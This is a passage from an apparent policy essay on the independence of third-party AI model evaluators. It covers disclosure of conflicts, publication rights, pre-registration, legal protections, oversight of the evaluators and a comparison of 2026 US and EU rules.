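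Later experiments found that disclosure helps in some circumstances. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. In 2019 Sah found that disclosure could make advice less biased when advisers were conscious of a professional duty to put clients first. In Malmendier and Schmidt's gift experiments, however, disclosure made almost no difference.

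These results suggest that disclosure will be most effective against ties an evaluator can avoid, such as shares or a consulting contract. An evaluator that had to list these ties in a public register, as Brundage and colleagues propose, might decide not to have them. But it can't avoid depending on the developer for access to an unreleased model, so disclosing that dependence can only warn readers.

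Readers then have the same difficulty as the students. Someone who learns about the Hugging Face investigators' free credits still doesn't know whether, or how much, the credits softened the report. However, named evaluators have more to lose by misleading readers than a student adviser did.

### Publication rights and visible redactions

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions, and that developers be allowed to remove sensitive information but not findings they dislike. Some current agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI already include parts of these recommendations. The rules do not cover anything the evaluator drops or softens before the developer sees the draft. The Hugging Face investigators' admission of pressure suggests that this risk is real.

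Fixing the plan in advance would do more to limit these earlier choices. Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, an evaluator would record its question, the version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needed before it began testing. It would have to justify any later change and separate planned tests from exploratory ones in its report. Dropping an awkward test would then leave a record. Including a pass mark in the plan would also leave less room for progress bias, though AI evaluators often have no agreed mark.

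A developer can also prevent a bad finding by withholding the evidence for it. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer could not pass by refusing access. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a developer refused access without adequate justification.

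Charnock and colleagues want detailed quarterly reports for the public, but Kalkar and colleagues would publish only a short statement of the scope, result and limitations. The full report would go to the developer, the body that oversees evaluators and, where necessary, a regulator or court. Restricting the full report would protect trade secrets and details that attackers could use. But if an evaluator softened its conclusions, hardly anyone outside the overseeing body would have the evidence to notice.

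### Legal protection

Developers' terms of service may forbid methods researchers use to test models, such as reverse engineering or automated data collection. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that developers should promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. This would mainly help people who work without a contract. They have the least to lose by annoying a developer, so protecting them would add reports from evaluators with few ties.

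For evaluators under contract, Charnock and colleagues propose one clause that protects them from legal action over tests within the agreed scope and findings reported through the agreed process, and another that preserves their whistleblower rights. They expect evaluators with these protections to narrow their tests and soften their conclusions less often. That is plausible, but the developer can still decline to renew the contract.

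Too much legal protection for evaluators could make it safer for them to be lenient. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would stop developers from suing over harsh reports, but it would also stop people harmed by careless or overgenerous reports from suing. In terms of the Gujarat auditor's inequality, the draft would reduce the penalty for a false clean report. Brundage and colleagues would protect only evaluators who follow established good practice, which avoids much of this problem.

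### Checking the evaluators

Back-checks seemed to make audit firms in Gujarat more accurate even where the factories they audited still chose and paid them. If that tentative result holds more widely, back-checks could help AI evaluation before anyone agrees on a new way to fund it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the overseeing body would review a random sample of evaluations, the most important ones, and those that attracted credible complaints. An evaluator whose evidence did not support its conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new assignments.

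Reviewers working from documents can tell when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence in the file, but not whether the evaluator chose easy tests or left out a troubling result. The most useful part of the plan may therefore be a protected fund for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto.

Repeat tests are demanding in AI because the second team needs the same model version, logs, computing power and confidential information as the first. A less demanding check is to test evaluators' competence, as forensic laboratories do with their analysts. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such tests into evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are real.

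Those who check the evaluators also need to be independent. Brundage and colleagues name AI companies among the possible funders of research into the quality of audits and auditors. If each company could decide whether to renew its grant, the checkers would face the same pressure they were meant to detect in evaluators, a problem that compulsory fees would avoid.

### What the law requires

The table compares the main rules as of late 2026. "Unclear" marks points that Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the American laws and bills does not settle.

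| Rule | Must developers have an evaluation? | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | No | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | Unclear |
| California AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | No | Unclear; auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | Unclear |
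| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, with exceptions, for developers that sign | The developer arranges it | The evaluator, within its confidentiality agreements |
| US FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months, if it passes | Unclear; the evaluator would need a federal licence | Unclear |
| White House accord, signed September 2026 | Signatories promise one | Not settled | Not settled |

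California's SB 813 regulates evaluators but does not require developers to use them. An organisation can earn an official designation by showing the state that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. This should help buyers avoid incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still choose the most lenient designated evaluator.

An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its safety requirements, according to Charnock and colleagues. A developer can therefore no longer avoid scrutiny by skipping the audit, though it can still look for a lenient auditor. The law also requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Its effect will depend on how the state interprets "financially independent", since an auditor that depends on a developer's annual fee is independent only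 in a narrow sense.

The EU's code requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, including after release. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign are presumed to comply with the EU AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January, according to Brundage and colleagues. Signatories must send outside evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office only as far as confidentiality agreements allow, so those agreements matter as much under the code as in voluntary evaluations.

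Connecticut will approve up to five evaluators in a pilot scheme, and companies that pass an evaluation can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. This benefit may persuade companies to volunteer, but it will also give them more reason to look for an evaluator that will pass them.

The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Department of Commerce license evaluators. Licensing could keep out the worst evaluators, but it would not by itself stop developers from choosing among the rest. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator would then face the most pressure when judging whether a danger fell just above or just below that threshold.

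In the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reports. The promise has no legal force. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the plans for outside evaluators did not settle how the evaluators would be funded, what access they would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, according to thezvi, although they fell short of its chief executive's September promise.

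### When developers can refuse

When access is voluntary, stricter rules give developers another reason to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this about unannounced visits, which would show evaluators how a company normally works but may be harder for developers to accept. Developers could also resist editorial control and random assignment. Evaluators who insist on all of these safeguards may be refused access, while a less demanding rival receives it.

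An AI developer that turns METR away can keep training and selling its models. In some other industries, refusing inspectors has more serious consequences. In the United States, nobody may slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, so a meat plant that shut out its inspectors would have to stop work. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

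*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests that public bodies could require developers to share model access with particular evaluators. Such a rule would directly address evaluators' fear of losing access, which pooled funding and limits on their other business with developers do not address. The rule would have to cover access to staff, records and internal systems as well as models, because otherwise a developer could still punish a harsh evaluator by answering fewer questions.

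Compulsory access would also require many more evaluators. Thurnherr and colleagues propose accreditation and public funding to help new organisations enter the field. More evaluators would make rotation and repeat tests easier. But Chile's vehicle inspections showed that new entrants can increase leniency when clients choose among them. Governments would therefore do better to take the choice of evaluator away from developers before the market grows. For now, the EU's code excuses developers from outside evaluation if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
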